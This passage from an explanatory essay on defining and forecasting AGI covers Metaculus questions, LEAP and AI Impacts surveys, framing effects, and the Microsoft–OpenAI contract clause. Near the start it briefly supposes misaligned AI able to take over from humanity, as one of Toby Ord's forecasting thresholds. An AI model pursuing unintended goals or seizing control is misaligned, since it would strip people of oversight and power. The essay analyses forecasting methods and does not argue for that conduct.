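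Toner and Ord draw different conclusions from the cloud. Toner would retire the term "AGI" in 2026, and thinks it stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT proved general in a meaningful sense but not at human level in most ways. She worries that three people can believe they are discussing the same thing when one means an existing chatbot with tools, another AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third a machine that works exactly like a brain. Ord agrees that people can already argue about whether AI is in the cloud, but he would keep the term as long as people check that they mean the same version of it.

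In practice they are closer than this suggests, because Ord names a more specific threshold for his own forecast. He wants to date the point when AI changes civilisation dramatically. For example, AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers didn't intend), has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. In an August 2026 interview summary, Wiblin gives Ord's threshold as the ability to take over combined with at least a doubling of scientific progress, and adds that it represents the deadline for solving alignment. A listener learns much more from these conditions than from the term "AGI". But Ord's threshold is still somewhat vague, because the conditions could be met years apart. An AI might speed up science long before it could take over.

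### Whether disagreement is a sign that AGI is near

The writer of the New York comparison infers from all the arguments about whether AGI exists that it must be very close. A commenter on *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* replied that people also disagree about what the second coming will look like, which doesn't make it imminent. Another defended the inference with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Let *p* be the probability of AGI before considering the dispute. Let *V* be the chance of such a dispute if AGI has not arrived, divided by the chance of one if it has. Then:

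P(AGI has arrived, given the dispute) = 1 / (1 + V × (1 − p)/p)

With *p* at 20%, the probability rises to 71% if *V* is 0.1, but only to 24% if *V* is 0.8. The argument therefore works only if disputes are rare when AGI has not arrived, which there is good reason to doubt. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare some near-future system to be AGI. Such a declaration would cause disputes whether or not the system was AGI.

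Even if *V* were small, the conclusion would apply only to the average meaning of the term. One commenter, for example, defined AGI as AI that builds Dyson spheres, structures that capture a star's energy. A dispute about chatbots gives that person little reason to expect Dyson spheres soon.

### Whether AGI would be a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection would apply even if everyone agreed on a perfect definition of AGI. In their May 2025 AI Snake Oil essay, they argue that a company's announcement that its system had crossed the agreed threshold would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety, because no particular level of capability brings an immediate change.

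They contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon was a real milestone because its explosion left no doubt that it worked, and because it had immediate effects. Its use contributed to a quick end to the Second World War and changed the relations between states. They expect AGI to lack both features. Its economic effects would depend on products, training, reorganised companies and new laws, which they expect to take decades, as they did with electricity and computing. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3%, and it was remarkable for how long it continued.

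This is also why they think people can identify AGI only in retrospect. They care about AI's effects, which depend on the world around a system as well as the system itself. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, so a laboratory test of the AI alone can't settle the question. Benchmarks provide immediate results, but developers can build systems that beat a benchmark without being useful in the real world.

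But people can forecast an event even if it won't be confirmed until much later. The committee that dates American recessions announced only in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. People still forecast recessions, and a company that had prepared for that one in 2007 would have benefited long before the announcement. The delay does mean that it takes longer to check who was right. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason not to wait for a declaration of AGI before acting, but a weaker reason not to forecast AI's effects.

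The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that automated AI research could be a real threshold. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will enter a loop of improving itself, and that the resulting models will be able to do what Narayanan and Kapoor assume AI can't do. In an article the two sides later wrote together, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the AI Futures group says it expects continuous progress that accelerates rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. Much of this acceleration could happen inside AI companies, so the decades that other industries need to adopt a technology wouldn't necessarily slow it down.

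Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research can speed up without limit, citing the cost of computing power, the need for data from real-world interaction, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. But they concede they could be wrong and want systems that give early warning of AI self-improvement. METR later estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which gives the AI Futures side some support, although a doubling is far from unlimited acceleration.

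If the AI Futures Project is right, the automation of AI research is a threshold worth forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor note that definitions of AGI don't capture self-improvement, and that AGI and self-improvement could each come without the other. Someone who worries about a self-improvement loop should therefore forecast the automation of AI research directly, rather than AGI.

Microsoft and OpenAI gave AGI practical consequences by writing it into a contract. According to the newsletter writer natlikethat, in *Why there is no AGI*, a clause in their deal let OpenAI's board declare that the company had achieved AGI and withdraw Microsoft's rights to its intellectual property. On 27 April 2026, natlikethat writes, the companies replaced the clause with a fixed date in 2032. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press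 reports that they had earlier signed an agreement tying AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A profit target and a date are both much easier to check than "AGI", which may be why the companies turned to them once large sums depended on whether AGI had been achieved.

### Dropping the term

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to stop using AGI as the field's guiding goal. They describe an "illusion of consensus", in which a shared word makes people think they agree on a goal when they don't. Vague goals also make claims hard to refute, because nobody can tell exactly what a result was supposed to show. They recommend pursuing many goals and describing each in highly specific language.

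They also consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition. They accept that the graded *Levels of AGI* reduces some of the confusion, and that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the problems. But they argue that people often like AGI because it gives the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They add that the words "intelligence" and "general" encourage hype however carefully a researcher defines them.

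This argument is mostly about what researchers should aim for, and people can sensibly forecast things that nobody should aim for, such as wars. But the illusion of consensus is a problem for forecasts too.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd says definitions are there to help people identify important concepts, so he doesn't mind if someone calls Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, an AGI. On a more demanding definition, under which an employer would prefer an AI to a human for almost any job, he thinks the model clearly falls short. This approach works well when people state which definition they are using, but they usually leave it out of headlines and conversations.

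Toner's replacement for "AGI" depends on what the speaker wants to say. People who use the term to mean that AI still has a long way to go could instead talk about AI far more capable than today's, or about superintelligence. She thinks superintelligence is still distant enough for a vague word to be useful. A LessWrong commenter replying to her *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* doubts this, because superintelligence may not be far off in some domains. If so, people will eventually have the same trouble with "superintelligence".

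Other people use "AGI" for a point after which everything will be different. Toner wants them to name the milestone they think will cause the change and explain why. Her examples are fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, AI that no longer needs humans for energy or chips, and AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration.

A specific milestone ensures that the speaker and the listener have the same event in mind, and makes forecasts easier to compare. The LessWrong reply adds that being specific also puts the speaker at greater risk of being proved wrong, which is useful to everyone else. But a milestone can be specific and still impossible to observe. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, so a forecast of conscious AI would be at least as hard to check as a forecast of AGI.

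The larger problem is that a precise milestone is often only a proxy for what people care about. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with two milestones. High-level machine intelligence, in AI Impacts' strict sense, is fairly clearly defined but would come after the developments that most need attention. The "point of no return", when people working to reduce the risks from AI lose the ability to make a significant difference, seems much more important. But it is vague, the loss might be gradual, and forecasting it requires forecasting narrower events.

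Suppose two forecasters both see a 70% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2030 (all numbers here are invented). The first thinks that if it arrives by then, there is a 40% chance of passing the point of no return by the end of 2032, and a 5% chance otherwise. This gives an overall chance of 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 5% = 29.5%. The second replaces the 40% with 80%, agrees on everything else, and gets 57.5%. The second forecaster therefore thinks the outcome they both fear is almost twice as likely, even though their forecasts of the milestone are identical. Because they named the milestone, they can see that they disagree about what an automated coder would lead to. A listener who hears only "70% by 2030" would miss that disagreement, so each forecaster also needs to say how likely the milestone is to bring about the change they care about.

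## Writing a question that someone can settle

After naming a milestone, forecasters must say how to tell whether AI has reached it. They do this through *operationalisation*, replacing a vague concept with conditions that people can check. On a forecasting platform, the written conditions that settle a question are called its *resolution criteria*.

The main difficulty is that the easier a condition is to check, the less it may have to do with what people care about. Suppose someone wants to forecast when AI will be as good as a family doctor. They could ask when a system will pass a medical licensing exam, which is quick to mark, but doctors do a great deal that no exam covers. A trial in which AI and human doctors each treated several thousand patients would be much better evidence, but it would take years and a lot of money, so perhaps nobody would run it.

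### "Weakly general AI"

The forecasting platform Metaculus has two well-known questions about AGI. A user called Anthony (2020) opened the easier one in January of that year as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It now has the more modest title *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. In the original text, Anthony wrote that AGI is hard to define precisely and that the question's definition stays close to established benchmarks. A single system has to meet four conditions, all easy for a typical college-educated person.

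| Condition | What the system must do | Has AI met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | Not shown |
| Common sense | Score at least 90% on a robust Winograd schema test, such as Winogrande | Very probably |
| School mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SATs in its training data | The score, yes; the limit on training data, unknown |
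| Learning a game | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, using only the screen and the normal controls, after less than 100 hours of play | Unclear |

In a Turing test, a judge chats with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can interpret only by using common sense, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big."

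In OpenAI's 2023 technical report, GPT-4 scored 87.5% on Winogrande and 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, where 600 was enough in 2016. Models have improved a lot since then, so the required scores are unlikely to delay settling the question. The limit on practice papers could delay it, because companies seldom disclose their training data, and data taken from much of the internet probably includes more than ten SATs.

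The Turing test is a bigger obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes it as the hardest of the four conditions, because judges can aim their questions at any weakness. In the traditional final, four judges each questioned every program alongside a human rival, in 25-minute rounds. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then discontinued the contest, so no system can win the prize any more.

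Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) was a question about the prize itself. It opened on 24 September 2021, and Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" 33 days later. The AGI question is safer because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win silver, which anyone could organise. But somebody has to pay for the test and find expert judges, and people could then dispute whether it was similar enough to the prize's own test.

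IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a shorter test in which people talked to a person and to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for five minutes, and took the AI for the human 73% of the time. This result doesn't meet the condition, because passing as human for five minutes is much easier than doing so for 25 minutes with a judge who is looking for mistakes.

The word "reliably" is also a problem. If a program imitated people perfectly, each judge could only guess, and would be wrong half the time. At least two of the four judges would guess wrong with probability 11/16, or about 69%, so a perfect imitation would miss the silver medal in almost a third of contests.

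Imitating a person is also not quite the same as being intelligent. Steve Worswick, whose program Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that a program that knew the exact population of Norway would seem less human than one that didn't. Commercial chatbots also refuse some requests in a recognisable way. A company would probably have to build a special version of its chatbot that could pass as a person, and it has little commercial reason to do so.

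A single "unified" system must meet all four conditions. Anthony writes that it should be able to talk about its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress during the game. This rules out a bundle of specialised programs. It is less clear how the requirement applies to a modern assistant that uses other software for some of its work. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, a trader in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against this happening because of the single-system rule and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

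Metaculus avoids some of these obstacles by accepting a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system can do all four things, without a demonstration. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The answer to a question made up entirely of tests could therefore depend on the judgement of three people. A slow decision wouldn't distort the date, though, because Metaculus uses the date when the system and its abilities first became public.

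### "First general AI system"

The harder question requires abilities that only some people have. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records the conditions as of March 2026. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a betting market on the same question, includes the programming test.

| Condition | What the system must do | Has AI met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Not shown |
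| Physical skill | With suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people, assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent | Not shown |
| Knowledge | Average at least 90% across a set of exam-style questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes |
| Programming | Score at least 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of coding exercises | Unclear |

Google reported an average of 90.0% on the knowledge questions for its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023. Developers seldom publish results on APPS, which dates from 2021, now that they have harder coding tests. A system may be able to pass easily even if no one has run the test.

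The conversation and the model car each require only one demonstration, which avoids the trouble with "reliably". But because of the car requirement, progress in robotics alone could determine the date. In October 2025, Anthony's page showed that forecasters expected weakly general AI in October 2027 and the first general AI system in June 2033, and a headline writer could call either one "AGI".

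Even copies of the same question can differ. The knowledge test covers 57 subjects, and the version on Manifold requires at least 75% in every subject as well as an average of 90%. By March 2026, Metaculus's wording required only the average. A model with 91% in 56 subjects and 40% in the last would average 90.1%, which would meet Metaculus's condition but not Manifold's. Since the Manifold market is supposed to settle the same way as Metaculus, a trader who reads only Manifold's text may misunderstand what would settle the bet.

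Both Metaculus questions consist of fairly short tasks. A system could do all of them and still be unable to run a project for several months, as many employees do. Another system could do all office work and still fail because nobody had given it a robot body or trained it to pass as human. The questions could therefore resolve before or after most people would say AGI had arrived. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the harder question would prove too weak, but only seven people had traded, so the figure is very little evidence. It is also unclear how many Metaculus forecasters are predicting when the written conditions will be met and how many are predicting their own idea of AGI.

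### Defining AGI by the work

A question can instead refer directly to the work that AI would do. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a question of this kind to its expert panel, LEAP. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
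- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

"Commercially available" excludes a system that a company keeps to itself, however capable. The reference to 2025 fixes the human standard, which could otherwise keep rising as professionals use AI to improve their own work.

The most demanding word in this definition is "every". AI may fail at up to a tenth of the tasks in an occupation, but it must meet that standard in all occupations. Suppose there are 400 occupations, and AI beats the professionals at 98% of tasks in 399 of them but only 85% in the last. It isn't AGI by this definition, even though it beats the professionals at about 98% of tasks overall.

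A footnote in the same summary instead defines the arrival of AGI as the first year that a commercial system outperforms "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. The human standard is higher, at top performance rather than the 90th percentile. But there is no cost limit, and a system could fail badly in one occupation and still qualify if it did most tasks elsewhere. The institute publishes the details of its questions separately, so anyone comparing the result with another survey should use the definition in those details.

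Toby Ord objects to thresholds set close to 100%. A reader of his Forethought essay had complained that his conditions for transformative AI, such as the ability to take over from humanity, were too vague for anyone to settle whether they had been met. Ord agreed that they were vague, but he didn't think a precise substitute would serve the same purpose. His example was AI that could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Forecasters would have to concentrate on how hard the last 1% is, and some of those jobs might stay with people because the law requires someone to be responsible or because clients value a personal relationship. The difficulty of replacing those last jobs has little to do with when AI becomes dangerous or changes civilisation.

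If "replace" means actually taking over the job, small differences in employment law can decide the answer. If the law reserves 1.1% of remote jobs for humans, AI can't reach 99% until the law changes, however capable it becomes. If the law reserves only 0.9%, AI can reach 99% by taking over 99.9% of the remaining jobs.

A lower threshold, such as 90%, avoids most of this. Forecasters can also give dates for several thresholds. If someone expects 90% in 2034 and 99% in 2050 (invented dates), a listener can see that the last few jobs account for 16 years. Ord's other objection still applies, because someone who wants to know how long is left to make AI safe has to work out how either date relates to that deadline.

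### Asking people instead of running a test

LEAP's definition is precise, but no one can check it with a test, because nobody has measured how well professionals at the 90th percentile did every task in every occupation in 2025. The institute asked its panellists to predict the panel's own opinion instead. They gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they would expect this agreement if it happens.

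If a panel votes on whether AGI has arrived, the votes are easy to count, and panellists can use evidence that nobody thought of when writing the question. A panel wouldn't have had to rely on the Loebner Prize, for example. The drawback is that forecasters then have to predict what the panel will believe. Panellists might take years to recognise AGI, or an impressive product might persuade them too early that it has arrived.

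The panel also has to exist when it is time to vote. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the project, describes surveys that will run through 2028, but the median expert expects the panel to agree about AGI in 2050, so the institute would have to keep the panel going for decades.

Readers can easily forget that the question was about a vote. The Forecasting Research Institute itself put the result under a heading that gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI and doesn't mention a vote. It explains in the text below the heading that 2050 is the date when a majority of panellists would agree that AGI exists.

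An earlier tournament relied on one person's opinion. In 2022, the institute had 169 people forecast various risks to humanity over four months, and one question was about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written extensively about advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, compares the answers with forecasts of other events by people in the same tournament. These are the superforecasters' medians:

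| Event | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| One system passes four tests, much like Metaculus's but without the model car | Median date 2060 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or changes the world as much as that would | 13% by 2070 |
| World output in some year is more than 15% above its previous peak | 3.8% by 2070 |

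A straight line between the forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives a 42% chance that Bostrom will have affirmed AGI by 2070. That is more than three times the 13% chance that AI will be able to replace human labour by then. The superforecasters may have expected Bostrom to use a looser definition, in which case both answers could be reasonable.

The forecasters may also have been inconsistent. The last two rows come from a follow-up survey that 78 superforecasters answered without the tournament's rewards or team discussions. Only about 30 had answered the Bostrom question. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the follow-up was under way. In that survey, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of the jump in output by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. These can't both be right, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Hadshar notes several such inconsistencies, so the gap between the Bostrom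 forecast and the others is only weak evidence about what the forecasters thought Bostrom would say.

A single judge can also change his mind or use a word in an unusual way. Bostrom was born in 1973, so a question that runs to 2100 needs a rule for what happens if he can no longer answer.

### A share of votes is not a probability

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, shows that a question about other people's opinions can go badly wrong. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

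The institute at first reported this as a "23% chance" of rapid progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that nobody had asked the experts for a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, for example, might think the candidate has a 90% chance of winning.

Here is an invented example. An expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway, because people disagree about how to describe progress. She could then give any of these answers, depending on how she understood the question:

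- 20%, if she thought it was about the probability of rapid progress
- 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25%, if she gave the average share of votes she expects
- 10%, if she gave the single most likely share

Anyone who wanted to recover her probability from the second answer would need two more numbers. Let *s* be the share she expects on average, *a* the share if progress is rapid, and *b* the share if it isn't. Her probability of rapid progress is then:

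p = (s − b) / (a − b)

With the reported share of 23%, an expert who expected 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if that scenario happened, and 5% if it didn't, would be giving the scenario a probability of 21%. With 70% and 15% instead, the probability would be under 15%. The institute didn't ask for those two percentages, so readers can't calculate the probability from the published share.

Panellists also had to choose the closest of three scenarios, so "slow" covered futures with even less progress than the slow scenario described. Even a real probability would have measured how likely a scenario was to be the closest match, not how likely it was to happen.

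The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report and announcement. Both now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. This corrects the description, but we still can't tell which question people thought they were answering, and at least one respondent has said that he misread it. An automatically generated summary below the corrected announcement still says that experts "assign only a 23% chance" to very rapid progress.

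Researchers at the institute defended the question because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Nobody could then score a direct forecast of it, but anyone can count votes. The researchers also thought the panel's collective judgement would be more reliable than any one member's. These are good reasons to include a question about votes, but they don't justify leaving out other questions. One critic suggested first asking experts for their own probability, then for the share of the panel they would expect to agree with them if each scenario happened. The institute could still score the predictions about votes, and it would also learn what the experts believed.

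The 2026 question about AGI is better in this respect because panellists gave a real probability, although it was still the probability that a majority would agree in a vote.

### When money depends on the definition

A badly worded survey question mostly confuses its readers. Microsoft and OpenAI had much more at stake in the clause that let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights by declaring that AGI had been achieved. The board would have been making that decision while its own company had a large financial interest in the answer.

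OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". In a contract dispute over that definition, each company could have found sincere experts to support its side. At the start of 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, about Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra and many others who worry about AI risks disagreed, and she called for clearer milestones.

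The companies' reported $100 billion profit test would have been easier to apply, though they could still have disputed whether a system was able to generate that much. Profits depend on prices and competition as well as on what a system can do. A company might earn $100 billion from a fairly narrow product that everyone wanted, or earn far less from AI that could do every job because its rivals sold the same thing cheaply.

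In October 2025, the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This took the final decision away from OpenAI's board, but the experts would still have needed a definition to apply.

In April 2026, a fixed date in 2032 replaced the clause. The date doesn't depend on any definition of AGI. Microsoft can now plan around it, but it will stay the same regardless of when or whether AGI arrives.

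## How wording changes the dates experts give

Even a question clear enough to settle can get very different answers depending on its wording. Researchers call this a *framing effect*. The AI Impacts surveys are a good test of it because they give randomly chosen groups of AI researchers different versions of similar questions. When two large random groups give very different dates, the difference almost certainly comes from the questions rather than the people.

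### How the survey worked

The survey of October 2023 is the best documented. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how the team looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues and found email addresses for about 20,000 of them. The team offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains that the invitation didn't mention risk, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to accept. Her team also had test respondents talk through the questions to learn how they understood them.

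Researchers gave these answers in 2023, and the answers are now more useful as evidence of how wording affects responses than as forecasts.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. Half, chosen at random, said how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities format). The other half gave the chance that the milestone would be reached within certain periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years format). Everyone kept the same format throughout the survey.

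Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, which gave a smooth curve that rises from zero towards 100%. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. If three people's curves were at 10%, 30% and 80% in 2050, the average for that year would be 40%. Newspapers usually quote the year when this average reaches 50%.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a person's answers exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found some fits were poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put that chance at 99.98%. But when he used curves that matched all three answers, the overall results barely changed, so the fitting doesn't explain the differences between wordings.

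### Every task or every occupation

The survey asked some people about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), AI Impacts' "every task" standard. It asked others about full automation of labour (FAOL), when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, the 1,714 answers about HLMI gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2047, while the 774 answers about FAOL gave a 50% chance by 2116.

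| Survey | 50% chance for every task (HLMI) | 50% chance for every occupation (FAOL) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Experts give a later date for machines doing every occupation than for machines doing every task, which is the wrong way round. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. If anything, occupations should come first, because people do many tasks that nobody pays them for.

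Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and the occupation question asks when machines "could be built" to do the work, so the time companies and laws take to change does not explain the later date for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues make the gap look less strange than it is by reporting the 69 years alongside Müller and Bostrom's looser definition of HLMI, under which a much later date for full automation would be quite reasonable.

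Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest a few possibilities. Respondents may not think of tasks and occupations as closely connected. The lead-up to the two questions also differed. People in the occupation group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job may have led them to give later dates.

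Only the task group was told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the average curve for tasks reached 80% in 2110. To bring that down to 50%, the occupation group would have had to expect a nearly 40% chance of a disaster that permanently stopped progress (80% × 62% ≈ 50%).

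The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations also depends on the probability chosen. The dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. In Adamczewski's rerun, the dates for an 80% chance were 2110 for tasks and 2843 for occupations.

The curve for occupations is so flat because respondents were split. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group who put the chance of full automation near zero and another who put it near 100%. The date of 2116 is therefore roughly where the two groups balance, and few respondents put the chance near 50% for that year. The average curve rises from 20% to 50% over about 59 years, or half a percentage point a year. If everyone had raised their probability by five points, the 50% date would have been a decade or more earlier. This is probably one reason the dates for occupations vary so much between surveys.

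Answers about risk showed a similar reversal. AI Impacts asked one group for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked another group for the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI, which is only one of the ways it could happen, and the median was 10%.

Readers mostly hear about the task date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the task date, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither. He recommends combining the answers, weighting each question equally, and his preferred method gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining them makes it harder to pick whichever date suits an argument. But someone who hears only "2073" can't tell that the experts' dates differ by decades depending on whether the question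 says "tasks" or "occupations", so it seems better to give both dates with their wording.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Someone with a settled view should give consistent answers in both formats, because the answers are points on the same probability curve. If they see a 50% chance of AGI within 20 years, they should answer "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked how likely AGI is within 20 years.

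The researchers' answers in 2023 didn't fit together like this. These are the median answers for HLMI:

| Format | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The survey gives the probability | 10% in 5 years | 50% in 20 years | 90% in 50 years |
| The survey gives the number of years | 10% in 10 years | 30% in 20 years | 50% in 40 years |

After fitting and averaging the curves, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% point was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years away in the fixed-years format. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

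The same thing happened with much more familiar work, such as Adamczewski's example of a retail salesperson. About 85% of people asked for the year when automation would have a 50% chance of having happened chose 2043 or earlier, but people asked for the probability by 2043 gave a median of just 50%. Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-years format also produced later dates in both 2016 and 2022.

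Many respondents therefore probably didn't have a settled distribution in mind, and worked out their numbers when they saw the question. Adamczewski mentions the view that expert opinion here is "undefined or unstable". Researchers can still have beliefs about the subject. Someone can think that HLMI is quite likely within their lifetime without having decided between 20 years and 40, and the question's format may then influence which they give. To show that individuals contradict themselves, AI Impacts would have to ask the same people in both formats.

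Another possible cause is that sceptics can answer differently in the two formats. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever exist can enter 0% in the fixed-years format, but has to name a number of years in the other. A few people gave enormous numbers, and the mean answer for a 90% chance was about 457,000 years. But the medians aren't sensitive to such extreme answers, and they still differ by a factor of two.

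### The survey published in 2026

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 addresses to take its newest survey, which collected answers in December 2024, and got 2,052 responses (10%). The team analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. It thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

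The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations has narrowed from 69 years to 56, but it is about as large in relative terms. In 2023, experts put HLMI 24 years away and full automation of labour 93 years away, or 3.9 times as far off. In the newer survey, they put them 18 and 74 years away, a ratio of 4.1. The researchers are still unsure why the gap is so large, but suggest that the definitions and the way the questions are asked contribute to it.

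Portfolio gives only dates combined across formats. The format effect appeared in all three earlier surveys, so the 2042 date for HLMI probably depends on it too.

### How much of the disagreement is verbal

If wording can move a date by decades, experts may mostly agree about AI and give different dates only because they are answering different questions. The raw answers from 2023 allow a rough check, because many people answered exactly the same question.

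Take the number of years until a 50% chance, in the fixed-probabilities format. For tasks, the median was 20 years and the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50. For occupations, the median was 70 years and the middle 70% ran from 20 to 200. The answers range from a few years to centuries, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms. If the answers to each question follow a lognormal distribution, whose middle 70% is 2.07 standard deviations wide, the variances are:

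- among people asked about tasks: (ln(50/7) / 2.07)² ≈ 0.90
- among people asked about occupations: (ln(200/20) / 2.07)² ≈ 1.23
- between the two questions, with equal numbers asked each: (ln(70/20) / 2)² ≈ 0.39

The average variance among people asked the same question is about 1.07. Wording therefore accounts for an estimated 0.39 / (0.39 + 1.07), or about 27%, of the total variance, and the other 73% is disagreement between people who read the same words. Some of that disagreement may also be verbal, because people can understand the same words differently, but it would be surprising if nearly all of the variance came from differences in meaning.

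A similar calculation compares the disagreement between people with each person's uncertainty. The median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. If one person gave both answers, their uncertainty would have a variance of (ln(50/5) / 2.56)² ≈ 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the disagreement between people. Each is about half of the total variation, so about half would remain even if all the researchers agreed on a median date.

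Experts can also disagree widely when the question is more precise. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Murphy and colleagues about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a likelihood of 81%, and another quarter gave 30%. People may disagree about how much help the AI can have, but there is little room to disagree about which problems count.

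In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. All three groups expected the longest tasks at that success rate to be between 3 and 3.5 hours at the end of 2026. Because they were given the same measure and had similar expectations for 2026, the nine-year difference seems to be mostly about how fast progress will be after that.

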